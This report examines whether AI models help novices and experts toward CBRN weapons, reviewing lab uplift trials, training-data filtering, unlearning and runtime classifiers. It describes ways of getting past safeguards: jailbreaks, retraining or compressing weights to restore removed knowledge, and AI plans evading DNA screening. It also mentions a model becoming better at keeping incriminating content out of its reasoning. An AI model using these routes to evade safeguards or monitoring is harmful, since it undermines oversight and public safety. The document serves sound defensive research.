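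Novices have also made large gains on tasks they can complete at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) had ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answer biology questions over two months, and gave longer coding tasks to 47 people with science backgrounds and programming experience. Participants with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But the models often did better alone than novices did with their help.

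### The Los Alamos pilot

The Los Alamos researchers tested whether such gains would carry over to a laboratory. They recruited ten employees with no laboratory experience and gave them all internet access, but gave only five of them OpenAI's o1 model. Everyone tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, which takes about three days. Three of the five people with the model succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it.

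With groups this small, the result shows very little. If the model made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still arise about one time in four. The gap also shrank when people tried again. The paper reports final totals of four out of five with the model and three out of five without it, although the separate attempts it describes include only two successes in the control group. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which makes the model's effect harder to isolate. Los Alamos was working with OpenAI at the time, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025).

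The pilot is more useful for its observations. An earlier version of the study used a ChatGPT model that could take video and audio, and the model frequently gave instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model didn't make this mistake, but participants complained that its long answers slowed them down.

### The Active Site trial

Between June and August 2025, the research group Active Site ran the largest public laboratory trial, in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reports the results. The 153 participants had minimal laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so some may already have known the subject.

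The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI tools. The models ran without safety classifiers, so classifiers did not block any answers. Both groups took a four-hour lesson in using language models, then had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training but no scientific instruction, and had to work out for themselves which materials to request.

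The five tasks together resembled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The main question, which the researchers registered in advance, was how many people would complete all three. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

Subject experts and forecasters with strong track records had expected 27% of the model group and 12% of the internet group to finish. Both forecasts were too high, and the model group did not show the expected advantage.

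However, so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculated that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The result is good evidence against the enormous uplift that some people feared from mid-2025 models, but it doesn't show that those models were useless to a novice.

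Other measures suggest that the models helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a gap just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was significant, at 79.7% to 62.5%. The model group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner, and for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more of its members reached the step.

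Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered the chance of success, to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the fact because so few people had finished, and it therefore deserves less weight than the registered comparison.

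If the ratio for harmless laboratory tasks also applied to attacks, the earlier invented baseline of 0.01 successful attacks a year would rise to 0.014 with the central estimate and to about 0.026 at the top of the range. Nobody knows whether it does apply, and an attack involves much more than laboratory tasks.

The trial left out much of what an attacker would have to do. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and let participants do the tasks separately rather than as one project. A real attacker would face those barriers, which supports the case for controls outside the model. But participants could not study at home, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image to the models. An attacker with more time and more practice at using AI might get more help from the same models.

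### Whether skill or bad advice held the novices back

If the novices failed because they lacked hands-on skill, better models may help only slowly. But if they failed because the models gave them bad advice, a newer model may already have fixed the problem.

Some of the evidence suggests that the barrier is hands-on skill. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches things that written instructions leave out. People who used the models more were no better at growing cells. Between the second and eighth weeks, the model group became less convinced that AI was helping, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped.

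But "tacit knowledge" covers many skills, some of them easy to learn. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), written for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, sorts these skills by how long they take to learn. The researchers estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to run a whole procedure reliably takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational skills, and that lack of experience is therefore a poor defence.

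The Active Site trial partly supports this case. Growing cells is a standard example of tacit skill, and over half of the 76 people without AI managed it within eight weeks, but only five of the 76 completed the core sequence. Jia and colleagues also point out that about 131,500 people earned US biology degrees in 2022, but most of them had teachers and a university laboratory. If basic skill is that common, a lack of it cannot be what prevents most attacks. Motive, materials and the harder kinds of expertise would then matter more, and motive and materials lie outside the model.

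*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, provides the best evidence for bad advice. It uses the model group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly, but many had requested both right and wrong pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. In the reanalysis, 27 people used a wrong combination and four more used a wrong method. The other 29 had a workable plan, and 12 of them succeeded.

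That puts the success rate in the lab as high as 41% among people with a workable plan. If all 60 had started with such a plan, about 25 would have finished the task at that rate, instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more capable in other ways. Even so, it suggests that poor advice accounted for a substantial part of the failures. Lack of skill accounted for much of the rest, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan did not succeed.

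### What a 2025 result implies for later models

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes in the transcripts and handle badly written questions better. The Active Site result therefore probably understates what a novice could do with a current model. The size of the understatement is unknown, because better answers to old questions don't show how many more people would succeed in a laboratory.

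Developers have since become more worried. In September 2026 Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that the underlying model could "meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon". Later that month, in another *System Card* (2026), the company treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having the same level of ability. These judgements draw on many tests and concern much newer models than the 2025 trial did, but they are a developer's reading of its own evidence. "Meaningfully help" also does not specify how many more people would succeed.

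Automation could weaken the skill barrier too. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, November 2026) describes a test of how much of a simulated laboratory procedure OpenAI's model can carry out on its own. If a robot does the handling, the operator's manual skill matters less. Access to the robot then becomes a barrier, and the companies and universities that own these robots would need to check who is using them.

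Repeating the Active Site trial would update the old evidence. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, published a proposal by one of the trial's organisers to run such studies about twice a year. Companies often release a model only days or weeks after finishing it, and four leading models came out during the trial. The trial cost $1.9 million, which is within the range for major biology benchmarks. The organiser thinks the main shortage is of people who can run such studies.

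The proposal assumes that a developer can tighten its safeguards if a later trial shows the need. This is reasonable for a model that stays on the developer's servers, but not for one whose weights anyone can download. The organiser also advises companies to build safeguards before that point, since good ones take months to develop.

Even a large effect in the laboratory would not settle how much danger the public faces. In a survey connected with the trial, forecasters considered a future repeat in which AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. A doubling would be very serious, but because it is smaller than the fivefold gain, the forecasters evidently thought that something besides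 laboratory success limits outbreaks, as those who think the main barriers lie outside the model would expect.

### Help for trained scientists

Both laboratory trials recruited novices, but *LLMs Didn't Help Novices Build Viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that help for experts matters more and will come first. Experts are already closer to success, so they need less help from a model, and they can ask it better questions and recognise wrong answers. But there are far fewer experts than novices, and being able to build a weapon does not give someone a reason to do it.

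Results from written tasks fit this argument. In OpenAI's 2024 study, experts gained more than students, although neither gain was significant. Anthropic later found that Claude Opus 4.5 nearly doubled the scores of people with doctoral-level training on a written virus-reconstruction task. In its 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview, which had 33 participants at that level, those with AI averaged 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, but no plan was fully workable.

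Current models still lack some of an expert's judgement. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five AI agents the records from 20 real laboratory projects and asked them to choose the next step. The best agent met 41% of the criteria, which the researchers based on the laboratory's actual decisions and which may therefore undervalue sensible alternatives. But a one-sentence hint showed that the models often had the relevant knowledge. A trained scientist could supply that hint and a novice usually couldn't, so the model may be more useful to the scientist.

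None of this shows that AI speeds up an expert's work at the bench. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports on a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT in which researchers used AI heavily but got less help from it in the laboratory. Anthropic also judged, "with some uncertainty", that its September models fell short of replacing the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

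Specialists used to assume that chatbots would mainly help novices, while biological design tools would help experts make more dangerous pathogens. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that AI coding agents make this division less clear, because they could help people modify or build harmful biological tools.

Scientists are hard to stop with barriers outside the model. They have practical skill, a laboratory and accounts with suppliers, and an order from their institution looks normal. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. Screening orders does little against someone who already has the material. Laboratories would have to rely on vetting, inventories and colleagues who report strange behaviour, and those duties would exist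 with or without AI.

### The thin evidence on the other three weapons

The public laboratory trials all concern biology. For chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, the main public comparison is Gupta and colleagues' planning study of a single model, which confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons.

The focus on biology reflects where experts expect the worst harm. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the top concern in a survey of more than 100 national security specialists was biology that could start a pandemic, not a chemical attack. But according to Pearl, OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that most of the worrying questions it detected in summer 2025 were about poisons. There is little public evidence of how much a model's answers help on that subject.

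The gap in evidence is most worrying for chemical weapons. Their precursors are easier to get than fissile material, and Aum Shinrikyo showed decades ago that a non-state group could kill with a chemical weapon. Researchers could run trials with harmless chemical procedures, much as the biology trials used a harmless virus. Until they do, the claim that the need for hands-on skill protects against chemical attacks rests mostly on history and expert opinion.

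### How outside barriers leak, and what developers can do

Those who argue that the main barriers lie outside the model have a good case that materials and skill still matter. Their conclusion about who should act is weaker, because AI can also help people get past those barriers. In July 2026 the OECD's AI incident monitor recorded a study by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Peking University in which AI agents produced genetic sequences and procedures that got past biosecurity screening. Laboratory work confirmed that the plans could be carried out (OECD, *AI Language Models Enable Biosecurity Risks by Lowering DNA Synthesis Barriers*, 2026). The entry is an AI-written summary, so it is better evidence that screening can fail than of how often it fails.

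This weakens the argument that a chatbot's safeguards and a DNA company's screening fail independently. If someone who gets past the chatbot's safeguards can use the same model to defeat the screening, then the screening depends partly on those safeguards.

Developers can also make the supplier's job easier. In a 2025 *Science* paper, Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues found that some AI-designed versions of dangerous proteins got past screening software. Before publishing, they told the companies concerned and worked with them to improve the software. The updated tools caught, on average, about 97% of the designs most likely to work. Screening companies could not easily have found the weakness without people who understood the design tools.

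Developers could make this routine by letting screening companies test new biological models before release. They could also treat a request for help in avoiding screening as a warning sign, and connect their laboratory products only to DNA suppliers that screen. These steps cost much less than a parallel system of material controls, which no AI company could run. But they would not fix the gap in the rules, because a supplier that doesn't screen gets no benefit from better screening software, and an AI developer has no authority to make it screen.

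## The case for mitigation in training

An AI developer decides what its model learns, an opportunity nobody later in the supply chain has. It has no power over DNA suppliers, but if it keeps hazardous knowledge out of the model, that knowledge will also be missing from every product built on that model, including products whose makers never thought about weapons.

Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model also protects against misuse when other safeguards are off or bypassed. Constantin reported that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. A model without the knowledge would have had little to reveal in those exchanges. Other safeguards can also be bypassed by jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its refusals. *Deep Ignorance*, a summary of a filtering experiment by the non-profit research group EleutherAI and its partners, argues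 that even a fully jailbroken model is unlikely to help with something it knows nothing about.

This argument supports data filtering and unlearning more than refusal training, which leaves the knowledge in place.

### Refusal training

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model predicts each of trillions of tokens (words or parts of words) from those before it, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make the correct token more likely. The model learns a great deal of science in the process, including some that is hazardous.

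Refusal training comes afterwards and uses far less data. Developers write examples in which the model declines dangerous requests and answers harmless ones, then train it to imitate them. They also have people compare pairs of answers, and reward the model for giving the kind people prefer. In adversarial training, they look for prompts that get past the refusals and train the model on those.

In January 2025 NIST called such safeguards "often brittle", because models would comply with a harmful request if someone reworded it. The safeguards have improved since. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published in September 2026, reported that Astra resisted jailbreaks much better than its predecessor. Half the prompts in one set of tests came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, so the model had not simply memorised the attacks. But progress isn't steady. The same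 month, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, across all kinds of harm.

Even a low failure rate can be a problem when an attacker keeps trying. If each prompt independently has a 1% chance of getting past the refusals, someone who tries 100 prompts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. One of OpenAI's tests accounts for this by passing the model only if it withstands every attempt in a series.

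Refusal training has an advantage over removing knowledge because refusals can depend on who is asking and why. For instance, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. A developer can also change what a model refuses without repeating pretraining.

### How a staged filter works

Filtering takes place before pretraining. Running a good classifier over hundreds of millions of documents is expensive, so O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, put a cheaper test in front of it. Their filter works as follows:

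1. A language model reads 24,453 documents related to biological threats and lists their key terms.
2. A program searches every training document for those terms. Documents with fewer than two of them stay in the training set without further checks. About 92% of the documents in the main training phase passed at this point.
3. The remaining documents go to a classifier, a small language model that the researchers trained on about 198,000 examples of hazardous biology, ordinary biology and general text.
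4. The classifier gives each document a score. The filter discards those above a chosen threshold and keeps the rest.

The keyword search is quick but crude, since a page about hospital hygiene may use the same words as one about weapons. The classifier is meant to keep harmless pages like that. A lower threshold removes more hazardous text but also more useful text. The classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

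### What Deep Ignorance found

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strongest filter skipped the classifier and discarded every document the keyword search had flagged, which removed 8.42% of documents from the main training phase and 9.36% from the final phase, which contained more specialised text. A weaker version added the classifier in the final phase only, reducing the share removed there to 4.96%.

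The researchers tested the models with the biology questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. A model can score 46% on the test by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25% by guessing at random. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance, and they showed no apparent loss of ability outside biology.

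The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, over 10,000 steps. The models still resisted relearning it, after more than ten times as much retraining as earlier safeguards had withstood. Retraining on ordinary encyclopaedia articles had no effect on the filtered models, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of hazardous text.

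This is the best evidence for filtering, but it comes from small models that the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered one reached 50% on the original WMDP test. Multiple-choice questions also measure recall better than the ability to plan or troubleshoot. The retraining took only about 17 hours on two specialised chips, so an attacker with suitable data could continue for much longer.

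### Anthropic's filtering study

Anthropic's experiment covered all four CBRN domains and had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared pairs of models that differed only in whether a classifier had filtered their training data. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing scores 25%, this cut the model's margin above chance by a third, from 8.7 percentage points to 5.8. Scores for general knowledge, natural science, code and prose did not fall significantly.

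Two-thirds of the measured knowledge therefore remained. Even the unfiltered model had little of this knowledge, so the experiment is stronger evidence that filters can be selective than that they would make a frontier model safe. Chen and colleagues described the models only as medium-sized, did not report how much data they removed, and left retraining for future work.

They also found that a classifier can score well in tests and still filter poorly. The most accurate of the six methods they tried was a large model with written instructions about what counts as harmful. It was too expensive to run on the whole training set, so they used it to recheck documents that a smaller classifier had flagged. With this check added, filtering no longer reduced the model's CBRN score but raised it slightly. The researchers suspected that the AI-written documents they had used to test the classifiers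 differed too much from real training data. If so, a developer needs to train a model on the filtered data to find out whether the filter works.

### Filtering parts of documents

Filters that discard whole documents lose a lot of harmless text, because a long, useful article may contain only a few hazardous sentences. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They either left the unwanted tokens in the text but did not train the model to predict them, or replaced them with a blank marker.

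The models, which ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, as a stand-in for removing weapons knowledge while keeping ordinary science. In the largest model, replacing tokens reduced medical ability to what an unfiltered model would have reached with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. Discarding whole documents reduced it only to what an unfiltered model would have reached with about one-thirtieth. The models trained on filtered data scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly reduced biology scores but had no noticeable effect on other subjects.

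Both kinds of filtering worked better as the models grew. This is encouraging, but a trend up to 1.8 billion parameters is weak evidence of what would happen in a frontier model.

Removing a subject from a model's training data can make it easier to train the model to refuse questions about that subject. Rathi and Radford used their best filter to produce a model trained without the medical tokens. After the same refusal training, it refused medical questions at twice the rate of an unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. The researchers think it had learned to separate familiar material from unfamiliar. However, the filtered models were poor at telling one branch of medicine from another, so a developer could not easily have them discuss neurology but decline questions about infectious disease.

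This result may apply only to knowledge. Other researchers have found that removing toxic language from training data can make it easier to prompt a model to produce such language. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the results differ because a scientific procedure depends on precise details that appear in relatively few documents, while offensive language doesn't depend on any particular fact.

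### Unlearning and its weaknesses

Unlearning is more convenient than filtering training data because it starts with a finished model, whereas a developer has to choose a filter before an expensive training run. The developer collects one set of texts covering knowledge to remove and another covering knowledge to keep, then adjusts the model's weights to worsen performance on the first set while preserving it on the second. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training to make the correct next token less likely. Another common method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's internal representation of hazardous text towards random values.

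Unlearning often hides knowledge without removing it. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes an experiment on a model that had undergone RMU, an unlearning method. Retraining the model on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of its hazardous capabilities, and the experimenters concluded that unlearning was no more robust than refusal training in this respect. Compression can also reverse unlearning. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that existing methods fail when someone stores the model's weights less precisely, which people commonly do to run models on cheaper hardware. The paper proposes a more durable method, tested on multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

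Training a model on false information about weapons has not worked well either. O'Brien and colleagues added deliberately wrong documents on biological threats to the final phase of training and found no convincing improvement over filtering alone. The false documents often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because they made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well. The Frontier Model Forum warns that false information could mislead legitimate researchers.

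### Training against later tampering

Tamper-resistant training tries to make removed knowledge harder to restore. One approach simulates an attacker during unlearning. It looks for the small change to the weights that would restore the most knowledge, then trains the model to withstand that change. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tested another approach on a model with 7 billion parameters. After retraining on 60 examples, a model with standard unlearning answered 63% of WMDP's biology questions correctly, compared with 36% for the more resistant version. The difference is large, but an attacker could retrain a model on far more than 60 examples.

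In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) moved the intervention into pretraining. They first discarded the documents with the most medical content, which made up 20% of the training tokens. Then, after every 50 steps of ordinary training, they ran one step of gradient ascent on some of the discarded documents. The table gives results for their largest model, which had about 1 billion parameters. "Loss" measures how badly a model predicts the right answer, so a larger increase over the unfiltered model means a greater drop in ability. The final column shows how much medical text was needed to make the model predict medical papers as well as the unfiltered one.

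| Method | Increase in loss, medical questions | Increase in loss, biology questions | Retraining needed (million tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning with RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 |

Unlearning does best on the medical questions but adds very little resistance to retraining. Suppression during pretraining makes the knowledge about 20 times as hard to restore as document filtering alone does, and it does less damage to the model's knowledge of biology than unlearning. Its advantage over document filtering was only threefold in the smallest model, so this method also seems to improve with scale.

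In absolute terms the protection is still weak. The largest model was pretrained on roughly 20 billion tokens, and training on about 2 million more, or 0.01% of that, was enough to undo the effect on this measure. Document filtering alone failed after 100,000 tokens, whereas the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood 300 million. The tests measured different things, however. Glarou and Jaggi stopped when the model could predict medical papers as well as the unfiltered model could, which a model may achieve partly by learning the vocabulary and style of such papers. *Deep Ignorance* tested knowledge of particular facts, and it also used larger models and removed a narrower subject. A claim that a model "resists" retraining therefore means little unless it specifies how resistance was measured and how much retraining was tried.

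### What companies disclose about filtering

Some companies filter out hazardous knowledge. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI's report on its open-weight model. OpenAI reused the CBRN filters it had built for GPT-4o to remove harmful content, especially on biosecurity. But Stella Biderman, who helped lead the *Deep Ignorance* project, told Fortune that the large companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining. In 2025 EleutherAI noted that no company had published all three of its filtering method, the amount of data it removed and a precise measure of the effect.

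Recent reports have not filled that gap. In the training-data section of Astra's system card, OpenAI mentions filtering to reduce personal information but does not mention CBRN material. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published under the EU's AI Act, describes the data as "filtered for quality and safety" and gives no details about weapons. In the equivalent section for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic lists only general cleaning methods, "including deduplication and classification".

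Either company may filter hazardous material without describing it there. But Anthropic judged that this model could meaningfully help a user make a known weapon, so any filtering it did had not removed the capability. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights. Fable adds safeguards for the general public, while vetted life scientists can use Mythos with fewer restrictions, so Anthropic separates the two groups of users with runtime controls and trusted access.

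Anthropic has a commercial reason not to filter training data too strictly. It reports that Mythos 5.1 leads on most of its life-science benchmarks, and a filter strict enough to remove the dangerous capability might make the model less useful to the scientists who pay for it.

### Inferring what the filter removed

The Frontier Model Forum warns that a model may infer hazardous knowledge from related science that remains in its training data. A filter can remove an explicit description of a procedure but miss the principles the procedure relies on. This concern is stronger because, as NIST notes, developers cannot reliably predict a model's capabilities from its data, size and computation.

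The experiments with medicine are somewhat reassuring, because the models kept most of their knowledge of biology, which overlaps heavily with medicine, and still did badly on medical questions. But the models were small and answered without much reasoning. A frontier model can work through a problem at length and combine facts from several fields, so this objection is stronger for frontier models. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that get through a filter.

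They reply that the model would have to do much of that work in its written reasoning, which would give a classifier more to examine. That reasoning may now be less useful to a classifier, because OpenAI found that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes there and less likely to include incriminating information. Those tests mostly concerned misbehaviour by the model itself, so they are only indirect evidence about cases where a user asks for help with a weapon.

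### Supplying the knowledge through search

Filtering keeps knowledge out of a model's weights but does not stop the model from understanding a document it is given. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on biology papers. Filtered models did well when they were also given the abstract containing the answer. Circuit breaking made models much less able to use the abstract, which is a good reason to combine it with filtering. But no defence the researchers tested held up when the model was retrained and then given the abstract with each question.

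The researchers argue that a model with a search tool may add little risk, because a person could run the same search. This holds for facts that anyone can look up and understand, but it is less convincing when the difficulty lies in choosing among sources, reconciling them and applying them to a particular problem. In the Active Site trial, every participant had internet access, yet about half of those in the model group who attempted the DNA task used the wrong materials or method. A model that reads the same papers more skilfully could help a novice even if it had learned none of their contents in training.

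The most serious objection to filtering training data for current products is that they routinely search the web, read long files and run scientific software. Each of these connections can supply the knowledge that filtering removed, and a deployer may add one after the developer has finished testing. Search also makes filtering less of a problem for honest users, who can look up harmless facts that the filter removed by mistake. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could restore knowledge deliberately, by training a filtered model and giving only trusted users access to a database of dual-use material.

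### Training the knowledge back in

Only someone who can change a model's weights can retrain it. That includes anyone who downloads an open-weight model, and sometimes customers of a service that lets them customise a closed one. The objection has little force for other users of a closed model unless someone steals the weights.

Where retraining is possible, data may be the main obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues note that creating the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000, and that a truly hazardous collection could be harder to assemble. It is still unknown how good an attacker's data would need to be, and in some fields the data is readily available. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) found in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that about $80 of computing restored what filtering had removed from specialised biological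 models.

### Losing useful biology

The Frontier Model Forum doubts that developers can cleanly separate hazardous biology from the knowledge that vaccine research needs. Filtering did little measurable harm to general ability in the published experiments, but general tests are a weak check for damage to related knowledge. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) warns that unlearning can severely damage safe knowledge close to the removed subject while scores on broad benchmarks stay high. In the table above, all four methods likewise hurt performance on biology but had little effect on general text.

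Removing knowledge from a commercial model would also be harder than the experiments with medicine suggest. A company could not sell a scientific assistant that lacked a whole field as useful as medicine, so it would need to remove a much narrower body of knowledge, whose boundaries experts dispute. Nobody has publicly shown how well that works in a frontier model.

Rathi and Radford propose making two versions of a model, a filtered one for the public and a complete one for vetted users. The developer would not have to pretrain twice, because it could make the complete version by training the filtered one on the dual-use material. This would preserve useful science, but the developer would then have to guard the unprotected model against theft and misuse.

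*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes keeping hazardous knowledge in a single model but restricting access to it. The model learns to refuse hazardous requests unless a special marker appears at the start of its reply. The company's software adds the marker, and a user who pastes it into a prompt still gets a refusal. This suits a closed service with trusted users. It would offer little protection for an open-weight model, because anyone running the model also controls the software and could add the marker.

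### What developers would have to do

Developers who accept this case have to decide before training what a model should not know, with advice from people who understand both the weapons and the legitimate science. They should train pairs of small models with and without the data filter, as Anthropic did, and test both on neighbouring subjects as well as hazardous ones. They should also repeat the tests after retraining and compression, and with relevant documents in the prompt. Publishing the share of data removed and the size of the effect would let outsiders judge the filter without revealing which documents it removed.

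The duty is strongest for developers of open-weight models, who lose most other means of control once they release the weights. A filter that uses less than 1% of the training computation is a reasonable precaution for them, even if a determined attacker could undo its effect. The benefit is smaller for a closed model that searches the web, and the loss of useful scientific knowledge may matter more. Refusal training is worth doing in both cases because it is easy to revise and seems to work well alongside filtering.

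Mitigation in training cannot determine who should have access to a complete version of a model, or whether a deployer should connect it to search and laboratory tools. It also protects only the models whose developers use it. The Frontier Model Forum warns that one company's safeguards may become obsolete if others train equally capable models without any, and an attacker can choose among them.

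## The case for controls at runtime

Before anyone uses a model, training has determined what information it can give and which requests it will refuse. Advocates of runtime controls think that is too early, because the same information can be harmless or dangerous depending on who wants it and why. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) gives the example of a scientist who asks about nuclear reactors and a spy who wants weapons secrets. Filtering the training data affects both alike. The operator, the company that runs the model on its servers, can see their requests, the model's answers and each account's history, so it has a chance to help the scientist and stop the spy.

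Runtime controls are also quicker to change. A developer that finds a gap in its data filter may have to repeat an expensive training run to close it, while an operator can tighten a classifier's threshold or suspend an account within hours. An operator can also withdraw the model. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, the US government restricted access to the model because of a jailbreak that affected cybersecurity. The Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals, and the company took the model offline worldwide, according to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that Anthropic dealt with the flaw and restored the model on July 1. The case concerned hacking rather than CBRN weapons, and the model was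 offline for weeks, but a developer that had published the weights could not have withdrawn the model at all.

### The layers, from first message to police report

An input classifier scores each user message before the model replies. If the score is above a threshold, the service blocks the request. Otherwise, an output classifier scores the answer while the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

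Some operators add probes, which are simple formulas that turn the model's internal activity into a score for harmfulness. The model has to compute that activity anyway, so probes add almost no computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

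The remaining layers are slower. Account monitoring looks for patterns over days or weeks, such as repeated attempts to get sensitive information, even if no single message would set off a filter. Staff then examine the most worrying accounts. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's investigators try to establish what the user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who the user is. The investigators ban the accounts involved, use what they learned to improve the classifiers, and share relevant findings with governments.

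Classifiers can block an answer before it reaches the user. An investigation usually starts after the user has received some answers, so a ban mainly prevents further help. The Frontier Model Forum also lists an experimental response in which the service secretly gives a suspicious user slower or worse answers. That could waste an attacker's time, but it could also seriously mislead a scientist flagged by mistake.

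### How written rules become a classifier

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented example of input and output classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trains them from a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted subjects in ordinary language. The version for chemical weapons permits explaining high-school chemistry but not scaling up production of restricted chemicals.

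A model without refusal training writes questions covering every category on the list, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software translates and paraphrases these examples and combines them with known jailbreak styles, so the classifiers learn to recognise a subject however someone phrases it. Another model invents new attacks from descriptions of old ones. The developers add a large pool of ordinary, harmless conversations and train one language model to score requests and another to score answers. The list of permitted subjects is essential for limiting mistaken refusals. When the company learns of a new threat, it can edit the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without changing the main model.

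Scoring answers is harder because the service can't take back text that the user has already read. The output classifier therefore predicts, after every token, whether the complete answer will be harmful. A single high score ends the answer, so the developers first train the classifier on each token's score separately, then gradually shift to training it on the highest score so far.

### Results for the first version

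Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to most harmful questions in a field. About 183 participated actively, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. No jailbreak in their 113 reports got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gave. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would have made it useless as a product.

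Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons. In automated tests, it reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to less than 5%. It raised the refusal rate for ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%.

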